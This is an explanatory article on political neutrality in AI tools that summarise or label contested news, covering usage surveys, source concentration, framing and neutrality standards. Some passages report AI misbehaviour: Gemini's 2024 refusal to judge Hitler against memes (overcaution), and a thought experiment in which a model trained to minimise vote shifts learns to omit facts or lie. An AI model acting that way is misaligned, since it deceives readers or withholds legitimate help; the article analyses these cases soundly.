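# Political neutrality in AI that summarises or labels contested news

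## How AI tools summarise and label political news

Artificial intelligence (AI) tools can summarise or label political news before or while people read it. Most of these tools run on a large language model (LLM), a system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. A summariser condenses one news report, or several reports of one event, into a shorter text. A classifier gives an article, an outlet or a claim a label, such as left, centre, right or unreliable. Both become politically sensitive when the news is contested, meaning that political camps dispute its facts, wording, importance or moral meaning, as they nearly always do with court rulings on abortion.

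### Where readers meet these tools

The simplest summarisers are built into web browsers such as Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet, and condense the news page a reader has open. Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) audited these summaries in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers* and found that they soften partisan language more often than they add it. The researchers call such browsers "editorial intermediaries" because search engines and social media feeds influence which articles people see, but summarisers also change the text before anyone reads it.

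Search engines also write summaries, such as Google's AI Overviews, which give a short answer on the results page, separate from the ordinary links. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok can search the web and answer a user's question from the results. In both cases the company's software picks the sources, whereas a reader who summarises an article in a browser has already picked it.

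Some news services merge several outlets' coverage into one account. AllSides, an American company that publishes news from across the political spectrum and rates media bias, uses its own AI tools to select stories and draft its Headline Roundups. Human editors check, revise and publish the drafts, as Gable and Brechter explain in *How the AllSides News Team Uses AI* (2025), and a line on the page discloses that an AI wrote the first version. At that time AllSides published no AI text without human review, though it had already written a notice to attach if it ever did.

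Labels can appear beside an article, or they can be used to filter out sources before the reader sees them. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, has described a chatbot from the company NewsGuard that uses information only from sources the company has rated as reliable. Readers also ask general-purpose chatbots to classify sources. In the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 33% of those who use chatbots for news said they ask them to assess a source's reliability, about as many as ask for summaries (34%).

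### How many people get news this way

Estimates of how many people get news from AI depend a good deal on how a survey words the question. The Reuters Institute, a research centre at the University of Oxford, surveys people in 48 markets. Its *Overview and key findings of the 2026 Digital News Report* (2026) says that 10% use AI chatbots for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier, but only 1% call chatbots their main source. Weekly use is higher in the youngest age group (17%) than in the oldest (5%). It is also higher among people who place themselves very far to the left (16%) or very far to the right (15%), which the Institute links to the greater interest in news that people at both ends tend to have.

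The Reuters Institute found no growth in weekly use of chatbots for news in the US, UK, France or Germany in 2026. But *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of US adults get news from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. These findings may both be right, because Haner's figures come from a Pew survey in late August, after the Reuters Institute had published, and "at least sometimes" is a different measure from weekly use. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026) reports that 8% of US adults had asked a chatbot about that year's elections.

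Far more people come across AI summaries without looking for them. Simon (2026), in *AI is becoming an information gateway*, surveyed nine countries and found that 57% of respondents had seen or engaged with an AI-generated search answer in the previous week, and that 20% had seen a bullet-point AI summary of news. Eddy (2026), in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results*, found that 59% of US adults see such summaries often or extremely often, up from 45% in 2025, though Eddy notes that some of the rise may come from people noticing them more. Seven in ten US adults get news from search engines at least sometimes, according to Reed (2026), in *How Americans Use Search Engines to Get News*.

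These search figures cover more than news, since people also search for things like recipes and train times. Google also turns off AI Overviews for some news queries, particularly about breaking stories, but leaves them on for background questions about the same events, as the Reuters Institute observed with searches about the Iran war. But when the Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), a British think tank, submitted 100 randomly generated news queries for *Revealed* (2026), Google produced an overview for 61 of them. The share of people who read an AI-written account of a political dispute in a given week is therefore probably well above the 10% who use chatbots for news and well below the 57% who see search summaries.

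### One story, step by step

Suppose a state legislature votes to raise the minimum wage. The legislature's budget office estimates that the law will raise pay for 400,000 workers and eliminate 15,000 jobs. A left-leaning newspaper leads with the pay rise, a right-leaning one leads with the lost jobs, and a news agency leads with the vote count. A reader asks a chatbot what happened.

The system first has to find material, and publishers strongly influence what it can find. Some license their articles to AI companies, while others try to block crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. The BBC has sought to keep AI companies away from its content, and in the IPPR test it did not appear in any of the answers from ChatGPT or Gemini. Yet Google's AI Overviews used it for 52.5% of news queries and Perplexity for 36%, even though the BBC blocks Perplexity's crawlers, as Tobitt notes in *AI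 answers cite ‘narrow range’ of top newsbrands* (2026). The user's wording also has some influence, because a search for "minimum wage job losses" tends to return different articles from a search for "minimum wage pay rise".

A model can also answer from its training data without searching, in which case the answer depends on the text the developer chose for training instead of on search results. In *AI News Audit*, Bridgman and Owen (2026) asked models from four companies about 2,267 Canadian news stories with web search turned off. For stories that predated the models' training cutoffs, 74% of responses showed at least partial knowledge of the event, and 92% of those gave no source.

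A search usually returns more articles than an answer can use, so the software chooses among them by rules the product company sets. Commercial arrangements, such as licensing agreements with publishers, can matter as much as editorial ones. In the IPPR test, the Guardian, a left-leaning paper whose owner has such an agreement, appeared as a source in 58% of ChatGPT's answers. The right-leaning Telegraph appeared in 4% and the Daily Mail in none. British readers can get a politically skewed selection even if nobody at the company intended it. IPPR calls its test small-scale, and it covers only one country, but ChatGPT was not the only tool to rely heavily on one source. Tobitt reports that, on average, 34% of each tool's citations of journalism went to a single news brand.

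Nielsen (2026), in *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*, used the Herfindahl–Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration, to compare the same data with other routes to news. AI answers looked much more concentrated. The index squares each outlet's percentage share and adds up the results, so one outlet with 34% contributes 1,156 points, more than the total for ten outlets with equal shares (1,000). IPPR's *AI's got news for you*, the full report on the test, describes AI companies as making "invisible editorial choices".

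Next, the tool condenses the reports. If the three reports on the wage law run to 2,000 words and the answer to 120, it has to cut nearly everything, including the governor's remarks, the objections of restaurant owners and the history of earlier wage laws. If it keeps only one of the budget office's two numbers, one side will like the summary better than the other. The product company usually sets the default length, and the developer's training shapes which details the model tends to keep. The user can override the length by asking for one sentence, or the choice of details by asking for the effect on small businesses.

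Wording is harder to trace to anyone. The newspapers may have written "raise", "hike" or "mandate", and the model has to copy one of these or use another word. Its word choices depend partly on the developer's training and partly on the product company's standing instructions, which users do not normally see. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that an audit of finished summaries cannot determine which of these mechanisms produced a given change. They also warn against assuming that blander wording is purely an improvement, because a journalist's emphasis and tone often convey how important or urgent an event is. If the right-leaning paper called the law a disaster and the summary calls it "a change", the reader is spared some partisan language but doesn't learn that critics are alarmed.

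The product may then label one newspaper "left" and the other "right". The labels come from a rating company or a classifier, and the product company decides whether to display them and how prominently.

Last, the tool may show where its information came from. Bridgman and Owen tested this on 140 Canadian articles with web search turned on. About half the responses (52%) contained a link to a Canadian news site, but only 28% named a Canadian source in the text that people read, ranging from 2% for Gemini to 54% for ChatGPT. When the researchers asked for sources directly, the rates rose to between 74% (Grok) and 97% (Claude). The models could therefore name their sources, and Bridgman and Owen call the gap between linking and naming a design choice. The gap matters for political news because a reader who does not know that a description of the wage law came from one side's newspaper cannot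 take that into account. Following the links would help. In 27 markets surveyed by the Reuters Institute, 4% of all respondents said they always or often click through from chatbots to the original news source. That is a little under half of the 9% who used chatbots for news, if their own accounts are reliable.

### Slant, framing and stance

AI tools can change the framing of the wage story when they summarise or label it. Framing means shaping how people understand an event by choosing what to stress, what to omit and which words to use. "Lawmakers give 400,000 workers a raise" and "Lawmakers pass wage law despite forecast of 15,000 lost jobs" frame the same vote in two ways.

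Stance is the favourable, neutral or hostile attitude a text expresses toward a party, politician or policy. For example, "The governor signed the bill on Tuesday" is neutral toward the governor, while "The governor caved in to the unions" is hostile.

Slant is the degree to which a text favours one political side through its claims, wording or choice of material. An article that quotes three supporters of the wage law and one opponent slants toward the supporters, even if every quotation is accurate and the writer praises neither side.

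Slant and stance often go together, but researchers have reason to measure them separately. Xia and colleagues score ideological slant on a five-point scale from far left to far right, and score stance toward Democrats and stance toward Republicans as negative, neutral or positive. If a conservative columnist attacks a Republican governor for signing a wage law, for example, the column leans right but is hostile to a Republican. A measure that treated all hostility to Republicans as left-wing would mislabel the column as left-leaning.

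A summary can be slanted even if every sentence in it is true, so checking its accuracy is necessary but not sufficient. For example, the budget office's report might have six findings, all correct, with three that please supporters of the law and three that please opponents. If a summary has room for only three findings, there are 20 ways to choose them. Two of these selections include only findings that please one side, the other 18 split two to one, and a fact-checker would pass all 20. With room for four findings, 9 of the 15 possible selections split evenly, but counting this way assumes that the findings matter equally, which the two sides may well dispute.

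### Rewriting and labelling

Summarisers and classifiers can both tilt a reader's view of the wage law. A summariser replaces the article with a new text, and readers can see what it left out only by opening the original and comparing the two. A classifier leaves the article unchanged but affects how people regard it. For example, the word "right" beside a headline may lead some readers to discount the report on job losses before they read it. If the label feeds a ranking system instead, the article may drop so far down the page that few people see it.

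Summaries and labels also have to be judged differently. A reviewer can check a summary against its source text, but whether a label such as "centre" is correct depends on where the person applying it places the middle of politics. A wage policy that counts as moderate in one country may count as radical in another. An outlet's label also covers everything the outlet publishes, including articles that do not fit it. Products such as NewsGuard's chatbot combine the two tasks by using ratings to select which outlets can contribute to a summary.

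### Three questions

Somebody makes a choice at each of these steps, whether or not they think of it as political. This raises the question of whether such tools should be politically neutral. In the Reuters Institute's survey, 45% of respondents prefer news that does not take sides, and they may want the same from AI. Even so, neutrality may not be possible, or right in every dispute.

If the tools should be neutral, what does neutrality require when outlets disagree? A summary of the wage law might give the pay rise and the job losses equal space, weigh them by the strength of the evidence, or report only what all three outlets accept. Each rule would produce a different summary. And whose values should the rule reflect: those of the model's developer, the company that sells the product, the publishers, a government, or the readers?

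## Should these tools be politically neutral at all?

Most philosophical work on political neutrality is about whether a government may use its power to promote one view of how people should live, for example by funding a church. Philosophers in this debate found that "neutral" can mean several things, and a news tool can be neutral in one sense but not in another.

### Aim, procedure and effect

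In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls distinguished three meanings of neutrality. Neutrality of aim means a government does nothing intended to favour one moral or religious outlook over another. Neutrality of procedure means it decides by a method people can justify without relying on contested moral views, appealing at most to values such as impartiality and consistency. Neutrality of effect means its actions leave no outlook more or less successful than before. *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025) recounts that Rawls thought neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably make the social climate better for some outlooks than others.

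In practice, neutrality of procedure for a news tool means applying the same rules to each side. Patten (2012), in *Liberal Neutrality*, calls this neutrality of treatment and gives the example of a public field that any group can book for a team sport. Neutral treatment can still have effects that aren't neutral. If a town has many softball players and only a handful of cricketers, softball will flourish and cricket won't, even though the council gave both groups the same rights.

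Patten also shows that neutral aims are not enough. A legislature could make one religion official without judging whether it is true, because it expects citizens to respect a state linked to the majority's faith. Most people would still call the policy biased. Something similar can happen with news tools. In the IPPR test, ChatGPT drew on the Guardian far more often than on the Telegraph. If licensing agreements explain that gap, the company had no political aim, but its product still treated left-leaning and right-leaning papers very differently.

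Almost nothing a government does would count as neutral in effect. Patten, drawing partly on Kymlicka's *Liberal individualism and liberal neutrality* (1989), argues that even basic liberties make it harder for dull and unpopular ways of life to keep their followers. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz set a stricter test that combines aim and effect: people are neutral in the full sense only if they help or hinder both parties equally, and act as they do because the effect is equal.

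### From governments to products

*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) argues that the principles philosophers developed for states also apply to private AI developers. Some do, but part of the original case for neutrality depends on the state's power to compel people. Patten imagines a town that taxes everyone to build a lacrosse facility. Residents with no interest in lacrosse lose money they could have spent on their own goals, which is unfair to them. A chatbot company cannot tax anyone, and readers who dislike its summaries can look for another tool.

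A news tool also has different things to be neutral about than a state does. Rawls wanted the state to be neutral between religions and philosophies of life, but a legislature still has to vote on the minimum wage, and one side loses. A summariser only has to report the dispute, so neutrality is easier for it in this respect. Raz thought neutrality was especially hard for states because nearly everything they provide helps somebody pursue some idea of a good life. In *The Impossibility of Political Neutrality*, Iwasa (2010) recounts the legal philosopher Wojciech Sadurski's reply that many conflicts are much narrower than that. A dispute over one wage law is certainly one of these narrower conflicts.

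Readers' freedom to leave matters less if they have few good alternatives or never chose the tool. In those cases, private companies can have duties like a government's. The philosopher Matthew Kramer argues that companies such as Facebook and YouTube run public forums and therefore owe neutrality to the people who speak there. Brown (2026), in *Free Speech and Artificial Intelligence*, builds on this argument and concludes that a platform needs a justification for making a post very hard to find, just as it does for removing it.

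The developer of a news summariser influences which newspapers readers hear from, though the tool is not quite a forum, since the newspapers never posted anything to it. Nobody is forced to use these tools, so the case for making them neutral has to rest mainly on their influence over readers.

### The case for neutrality

One reason for neutrality is respect for readers' judgment. The philosopher Charles Larmore argues that we respect people by engaging their ability to think and act on reasons, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*. A summary of the wage law that leaves out the lost jobs doesn't respect readers in this way, because it withholds information they need to make up their minds.

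It is less clear that a tool would disrespect readers by giving all the evidence and then concluding that a law is a good idea. If we owe respect only to people's capacity to reason, a conclusion that comes with its reasons seems fine. But the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some doctrines are so central to people's search for meaning that an official verdict against them marks those people as less worthy citizens. This would be a reason for a tool to withhold its verdict on abortion, but a weaker reason to do so on the minimum wage, which few people build their identity around.

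Informed people also disagree in good faith, and an AI company has no special authority to settle their disagreements about values. The budget office's figures imply about 27 pay rises for every lost job, and no economist can calculate whether that is a good trade. This argument doesn't apply to plain facts such as the vote count, and how many views it covers depends on how reasonable a view must be to qualify. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a demanding standard, under which a view qualifies only if the people who hold it would keep it as they learned more and reflected on it. A looser standard requires only that they would keep it given the evidence they have, so a tool would have to be neutral toward many more views.

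A tool can also be neutral on questions that do not warrant it. The Free Systems newsletter essay *AI's Political Architecture* recalls that in February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot would not say whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society. Google soon fixed the problem. The essay argues that tools should lay out the main perspectives when a question depends on competing values, and state a conclusion when the evidence is overwhelming.

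The best reason for these tools to be neutral is probably their reach. A partisan columnist's readers mostly know the columnist's politics, and other columnists push the other way. One AI model may write summaries for millions of people who don't know which way it leans. If a tool with 20 million users changed the vote of one user in a hundred, all in the same direction, it would move 200,000 votes. Chatbots have shifted people's voting intentions in experiments, which suggests that the worry is plausible.

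A company that serves many people can't work out the right position on everything they ask. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) gives the example of Nagorno-Karabakh, a territory that Armenia and Azerbaijan have fought over. When the researcher Emillie de Keulenaar asked language models which country it belongs to, the answer depended on whether she asked in Armenian or Azerbaijani. Users of a large product will raise thousands of such disputes that its designers never thought about, so it needs a sensible default. Stray argues that the default should be to treat people on each side with equal respect, which doesn't require judging their views equally good.

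Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* that, just as mediators need to be neutral for both sides to keep dealing with them, a society needs some sources of information that opponents both trust. They call a number of broadly trusted AI models "an essential public good", but do not think every AI has to be neutral.

### Which kind of neutrality is impossible?

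Fisher and colleagues argue that true neutrality is impossible, in theory and with current technology. But "neutrality" has several meanings, and most of the impossibility arguments don't rule out procedural neutrality.

One objection to political neutrality is that every text adopts some position. Fisher and colleagues point out that even a commitment to neutrality favours particular values, such as tolerance and civility. Iwasa makes a similar argument, quoting the legal scholar Michael Perry, who holds that nobody can give a neutral justification for neutral politics. This is a good objection to the claim that neutrality rests on no values, but it does not show that a summariser can't treat two parties alike. Patten describes neutrality as a "downstream" value, one that people adopt for reasons that are not themselves neutral. A country that stays out of a war between two neighbours to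 keep a third as a friend is still neutral in the war. Likewise, a news company can admit that it values tolerance and informed voters, and be neutral about the wage law for that reason.

Another argument is that the political centre is itself a position, since moderates have opinions too. Iwasa illustrates a related point with numbers. Suppose one citizen wants −4 units of some public good and another wants 6. A state that supplies 1 unit is equally far from both, but it fully satisfies a third citizen who wants exactly 1. If the state supplied 1,000 units instead, it would be 1,004, 994 and 999 units away from what the three wanted. These distances are within about 1% of each other, but nobody is happy. A chatbot that refuses to discuss the wage law is neutral in much the same way, because it treats all sides about equally and satisfies none of them.

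The centre is itself a political position, so a summary doesn't become neutral by taking the midpoint between opposing views. A summary that calls a wage law a modest step with some benefits and some costs has taken the moderate's view. This objection doesn't rule out neutral procedures, because a summary can report each camp's main argument under the same rules without endorsing a compromise. Somebody still has to decide which camps to include, and moderates may be one of them. The objection is harder to answer for classifiers, because the label "centre" is a claim about where the middle lies.

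Fisher and colleagues also argue that inaction favours the stronger side. Iwasa retells the philosopher Alan Montefiore's story about a father whose two children each want his support in a quarrel. The older, stronger child wins whether the father stays out of it or helps both equally. Similarly, a chatbot that won't discuss the wage law may help whichever side can afford more advertising.

This rules out neutrality of effect, and it shows that silence is not automatically neutral. Yet the father may have had no wish to favour either child, and he treated them alike. Raz concluded from the story that neutrality and fairness are different, and that being neutral is sometimes unfair. So the story is better read as a serious argument that neutrality of procedure may not be good enough. For example, a summariser might quote every group that issued a press statement. That rule is the same for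 everyone, but the restaurant owners' association has a press office and the dishwashers probably don't.

Another argument is that nobody can tell whether neutrality has been achieved, because consequences are uncertain and intentions are hidden. This does make neutrality of effect and of aim hard to check. Neutrality of procedure is easier to check from outside, because a researcher can give a tool two versions of a story with the parties' names swapped and compare the summaries.

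The technical arguments are about how developers build models. Training data contain human biases, and so do the judgments of the people who rate a model's answers. LLMs also choose their words partly at random, and Fisher and colleagues note that a model could therefore be neutral on average and still be biased in a particular answer. For example, a summary that keeps three of the budget office's six findings cannot be evenly split, but half of the possible selections favour supporters of the law and half favour opponents, so a tool that chose at random would favour neither side on average over many stories. These arguments rule out a guarantee that every answer is neutral, but they are not a reason to stop trying to make answers neutral.

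### Neutrality by degrees

Fisher and colleagues reach a similar conclusion. They take from Raz the idea that neutrality "can be a matter of degree" and propose eight ways to approximate it. If all the findings matter equally, a summary with two for each side is more neutral than one with three for one side and one for the other, even if perfect neutrality does not exist.

Iwasa, however, reads the same book as an argument that the state can't even approximate neutrality. Raz argues that whether an act is neutral depends on the baseline it is compared with. When Ethiopia and Somalia were at war, Uruguay had no trade with either. Suppose it could have sold a useful commodity that only one of them was short of. Starting to sell would have broken Uruguay's neutrality compared with what it had done before, but refusing would have hindered the country with the shortage compared with what Uruguay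 could have done. Raz thought there was no rational ground for choosing one baseline over the other.

The two readings are compatible if we can only speak of degrees of neutrality after choosing a baseline. Raz's section title, "The Impossibility of Strict Political Neutrality", is consistent with this. If most news outlets stress the lost jobs, a summary that does the same is neutral compared with the coverage, but perhaps not compared with the budget office's report. A company that advertises "more neutral" summaries should therefore say what it is comparing them with.

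### What neutrality might cost

Neutrality could also make a tool less accurate. Fisher and colleagues warn that the quality of information may differ between political camps, so that a neutral tool has to include worse material from one of them. This is a strong objection to any rule that guarantees both camps equal space, but a weaker one to checking every claim by the same standard, which would keep out false claims whoever made them. One camp might then lose more of its claims than the other, and would probably blame the standard. If neutrality and accuracy do conflict, neutrality need not take priority. Patten treats it as a weighty reason that other reasons sometimes outweigh, and readers' interest in the truth is surely one of them.

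Companies also have speech rights, at least in the United States. In 1974 the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), it reasoned that social media companies make expressive choices when they use their own standards to decide what appears in users' feeds. Brown thinks this reasoning arguably covers an AI company that stops its chatbot from producing certain kinds of speech. But Brown calls the argument US-centric and doubts that users see a message in every such rule.

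If the reasoning does apply, it limits what a government can require, but it does not settle what a company ought to do. People can have a right to do something and still be wrong to do it. For example, readers can fairly complain about a newspaper that slants every story, even though its owner may legally do so.

People invoke readers' own rights to argue both for and against regulation. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh and colleagues argue that citizens increasingly rely on AI for information, so a law restricting what it produces about abortion or climate change could keep them from arguments they would find persuasive. The philosopher Rubén Marciel also defends a right to information, arguing that citizens need to be well informed and need their fellow citizens to be well informed too. Brown explains that Marciel's version could support either leaving the media alone or legally requiring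 private media to present different views fairly.

### A machine that never changes a vote

Neutrality of effect remains tempting because many people's greatest fear about AI is that it will influence elections. Stray describes how a developer could try to achieve it directly, by having many people discuss an election with a model, measuring how their voting intentions changed, and training the model to minimise that change. After enough rounds, the model might have almost no effect on how people planned to vote. Developers already use human ratings in a similar way to make models more helpful.

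Stray objects that this training would penalise every change of mind, even one made for good reasons. Suppose a reader supports the wage law because they believe it won't cause job losses. The estimate of 15,000 lost jobs might change their mind, so the model would score better if it left the estimate out, argued against it, or lied. AI safety researchers had already noticed the same problem with robots. A robot that loses points for any change in its surroundings has an incentive to stop other people from making changes too.

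The developer could instead penalise only the net shift, so that changes in opposite directions cancel out. This doesn't help much, because if accurate reporting of a scandal loses one candidate votes, the model would have to play the scandal down or find equally damaging news about the opponent.

Stray concludes that a chatbot's influence should be judged by why people changed their minds. A shift toward one candidate may be legitimate if better arguments caused it, but not if the chatbot left out key facts or perspectives. This seems a decisive reason not to train tools to have zero effect on readers' views, but effects still matter. If a tool's summaries keep moving readers in one direction, its developer has good reason to check what the summaries leave out. The most useful comparison would be with people who read the full articles, since any difference between the two groups would have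 to come from the summarising.

### Openly partisan tools

The main alternative to neutral tools is a market of openly partisan ones. A conservative summariser would compete with a progressive one, and readers would choose between them or compare them. Fisher and colleagues call this "neutrality through diversity", because any balance would come from the market as a whole. The advantages are that openly partisan tools don't mislead anyone about their politics, and that no company or government has to define neutrality for everybody else. Stray and colleagues accept that there are good arguments for AI designed for advocacy.

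American news was once openly partisan. In 1870, almost 90% of the urban daily papers that covered politics advertised a link to a party, according to work by the economists Gentzkow, Glaeser and Goldin cited by Free Systems. By contrast, from 1949 to 1987 the Fairness Doctrine required licensed broadcasters to cover controversial issues and present contrasting views, partly because frequencies were limited. Many people believe that it led stations to avoid controversy instead. Regulators repealed it partly on the grounds that technology had given Americans a huge choice of news sources.

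Whether these tools should be neutral therefore depends largely on whether they are scarce, like broadcast frequencies, or plentiful, like newspapers. They are a bit of both. Almost anyone can write partisan instructions for an existing model and release the result as a new product. But few companies can afford to train a leading model, so several products that look different may share one model and its leanings. The leading models have not been very diverse politically either. In tests by Stray and colleagues, the ordinary answers of four out of five models were more popular with liberals than with conservatives, and only Grok's were about equally popular with both.

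Fisher and colleagues list other problems. Some groups may lack the money to build a tool, and people who consult several may get contradictory answers and not know how to interpret them. Users also need to know which way each tool leans, which companies do not usually disclose. Comparing tools also takes effort, and people who rarely click through from a chatbot to the original source are unlikely to check a second chatbot. Stray objects that we can do better than steering citizens into "congenial filter bubbles".

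Partisan tools might still win if readers preferred them, and Fisher and colleagues cite studies in which people liked models that reinforced their own views. But the preference may be fairly weak. Stray and colleagues found that approval of balanced answers was, on average, less than 10% lower than approval of answers written for the reader's own side. The gap was much larger on some issues, reaching 26% for conservatives on abortion. Approval in a survey also may not predict which product people would choose.

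Partisan tools are easiest to defend when readers have chosen them for their politics. Someone who installs a party's news app expects it to favour that party. A summary at the top of a search page or inside a browser reaches people of every political view. Most of them came for something else, and they have little reason to suspect a slant. The duty to be neutral, at least in aim and procedure, is strongest for these tools.

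## What neutrality requires when outlets disagree

A developer who wants a news tool to apply the same rules to all sides still has to choose the rules. An invented story shows why the choice matters. One Saturday, tenants walk to city hall to demand a rent freeze. Police put the crowd at 4,000, while the organisers say 12,000. About 30 people break shop windows. One newspaper calls the event a march and another calls it a riot. One puts the story at the top of its front page and another on page nine. A news website reports that a protester has died in hospital, but the hospital denies it. The papers also disagree in their editorials about whether a rent freeze would be just.

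An AI tool with 120 words to describe the protest therefore faces disagreements about an estimate, a word, importance, a fact and a value. It could apply any of five standards, but each fails badly for at least one of these disagreements.

### Five standards

The simplest standard is to give each side equal space. People often appeal to a similar standard when they accuse the media of bias. Michael Prescott, a former adviser to the BBC on editorial standards, complained that the BBC had made a critical film about Donald Trump without making an "equally aggressive" one about Kamala Harris. Prospect's *The BBC has bigger impartiality problems than its coverage of Trump* calls this "a bizarre notion of editorial equivalence", because Trump's behaviour was unusual enough to deserve special scrutiny.

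The midpoint standard takes the average of two figures, or a word or position somewhere between two extremes.

Due weight, an idea from Wikipedia's neutrality policy, gives each view space in proportion to its support in reliable sources. Under the current version of the policy, editors should represent all significant views from reliable sources "fairly, proportionately, and, as far as possible, without editorial bias". Wikipedia's co-founder Sanger quotes and criticises this version in *Revive the original neutrality policy*.

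British broadcasters follow a related rule called due impartiality. Ofcom's *Section Five*, the part of the UK media regulator's code that covers impartiality, defines "due" as appropriate to the subject and the programme, so broadcasters need not divide time equally or include every argument. In a letter to the Daily Telegraph, Ofcom stressed that the rule does not mean "strictly impartial" or "neutral". Ofcom's *BBC Online Material Code* (2026), a draft for consultation, would apply nearly the same definition to what the BBC writes on its websites and apps, but neither code covers chatbot companies.

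Wikipedia, Ofcom and the draft BBC code all require proportionate weight, but they base it on different things. Wikipedia uses reliable sources, while Ofcom uses the subject, the type of programme and what the audience expects. For elections, the draft BBC code also requires evidence of each party's past or current support. A view that many voters but few scholars support could therefore get a lot of space under one rule and very little under another.

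The standard of fidelity with attribution requires the tool to report each claim as its source made it and to name the source. Source fidelity is the degree to which a summary keeps the claims, emphasis and attitude of the original text. This standard offers little protection against one-sided summaries if the tool uses only one outlet. Forum AI's *How to Train AI to Tell the Truth About Politics* describes a test in which ChatGPT based its whole answer about why the US and Israel bombed Iran on Al Jazeera's reporting.

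Finally, the tool can use its own judgment, which means weighing the evidence and telling the reader what it supports. Here is roughly what each standard would produce for the protest:

| Disagreement | Equal space | Midpoint | Due weight | Fidelity with attribution | Own judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd size | Both figures | 8,000 | More prominence for the better-supported figure | "Police said 4,000, organisers 12,000" | A new estimate, perhaps from photographs |
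| "March" or "riot" | Both words | "Unrest" | The word most reliable outlets use | Each paper's word in quotation marks | A description of what people did |
| Importance | No clear answer | The middle of the page | Prominence in proportion to coverage | A note of where each paper put the story | The tool's own ranking |
| The death | One sentence for the website, one for the hospital | "May have died" | The hospital's account, with little or nothing on the website's | "A website reported a death, which the hospital denies" | A statement that he did or did not die |
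| The rent freeze | The same number of words for and against | A case for a partial freeze | Space in proportion to each view's support | Each side's argument under its own name | A verdict on the policy |

### The size of the crowd

The midpoint of the police estimate (4,000) and the organisers' estimate (12,000) is 8,000, a figure that nobody reported and no evidence supports. Using it would also reward exaggeration, because every extra thousand the organisers claim would add 500 to the summary's figure. There is also more than one way to calculate a middle. The geometric mean, which differs from each estimate by the same ratio, is about 6,900.

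An old BBC newsroom note, later an exhibit in the Leveson Inquiry into the British press, told journalists to avoid news agencies' crowd estimates, because the BBC had not been present and found such figures hard to defend when readers challenged them. It told them to attribute numbers only to the police or the organisers, and to give both figures if they could. The same reasoning applies to AI tools, because their developers have no reporters at the scene.

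Naming the sources also lets a reader see how both figures might be right. The police may have counted the people outside city hall at two o'clock, while the organisers counted everyone who joined during the afternoon.

Attributing each figure to its source can make a weak estimate look as good as a strong one. Suppose the police put a crowd at 4,000 and the organisers put it at 12,000. A photograph taken at the busiest moment shows the crowd filling 500 metres of a street 10 metres wide, an area of 5,000 square metres. The police figure implies 0.8 people per square metre and the organisers' figure implies 2.4, which is fairly tightly packed. If the people in the photograph have plenty of room, there were far fewer than 12,000 of them at that moment.

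An AI tool could do this calculation itself, but that would add a third estimate to the dispute. Ofcom's *Guidance Notes Section Five* (2025) advises broadcasters to take care before making unequivocal statements about contentious matters such as statistical findings. The tool should give both figures with their sources, and add an independent count if somebody has published one. If there is only room for one word, the tool can say "thousands", which is true on either estimate.

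### "March" or "riot"

Both "march" and "riot" could be accurate. Most of the crowd walked peacefully to city hall, which is a march. In English law, a riot needs only 12 people who use or threaten violence together for a common purpose, in a way that would make a reasonable person fear for their safety. Thirty people breaking windows might qualify. But a headline applies one word to the whole crowd, so readers who see "riot" may picture thousands of people breaking windows.

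Wikipedia's page on neutral point of view (NPOV) disputes warns that an article's title or manner of writing can imply that one side is right even when the facts are fairly stated. Sanger gives the example of an article that Wikipedia titled "Grooming gang moral panic in the United Kingdom" for four months. He argues that even if the seriousness of the crimes had been exaggerated, Wikipedia should not have settled the matter for readers, least of all in a title.

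Giving both descriptions equal space would produce something like "a march or riot", which wrongly suggests that no witness could tell which it was. Taking the midpoint would produce a vague word such as "unrest", much like the softer language that browser summaries tend to use, and wouldn't tell the reader whether anyone broke anything. Giving outlets due weight would mean using the word most reliable ones use. But if seven papers out of ten write "march", several may have copied one news agency, so the tool would be counting the same source several times. Attributing each word to the outlets that use it is accurate, but takes up much of a short summary.

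The best solution is for the tool to use limited judgment and replace the label with a description of what people did: "Thousands marched, and about 30 people broke shop windows." Readers can choose their own label. The two numbers also give a sense of proportion, since 30 people are 0.75% of a crowd of 4,000 and 0.25% of a crowd of 12,000.

Some labels are much harder to replace because people disagree about how the word applies even when they agree on many of the facts. Stray asked a small language model several times whether the war in Gaza was a genocide. One answer was that it was not a clear example, another was that the evidence suggested it might be, and a third gave arguments for and against. A description of events can't replace an answer here, because the reader asked about the word. The tool's answer should include who uses the word, who rejects it, and why.

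### Front page or page nine

A reader who asks about a protest has already decided that it is important enough to summarise, but an AI compiling a five-story morning digest has to make that decision itself. Giving each side of a dispute equal space doesn't help the AI choose between a protest and a flood. If one outlet puts the protest on page one and another puts it on page nine, there is no reason to think that it belongs on page five.

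Due weight would give the protest prominence in proportion to the coverage it received. Outsiders can check this rule, but editors choose lead stories partly because they expect them to sell. The rule would also repeat any omission that most papers shared. Similarly, under Ofcom's guidance, broadcasters may have to provide alternative viewpoints on a contentious political issue even when the rest of the media gives the issue little coverage.

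If a tool balances its coverage only over time, for example by leading with a tenants' protest one week and a landlords' protest the next, someone who reads a single summary doesn't benefit from that balance. Ofcom's *Slides relating to major matters* shows a similar problem in broadcasting. Ofcom found that CGTN, a Chinese international broadcaster, had breached Ofcom's impartiality rules in covering the Hong Kong protests. CGTN replied that it had presented the protesters' views in other news broadcasts, but it had not explicitly linked those programmes or told viewers that another view was coming.

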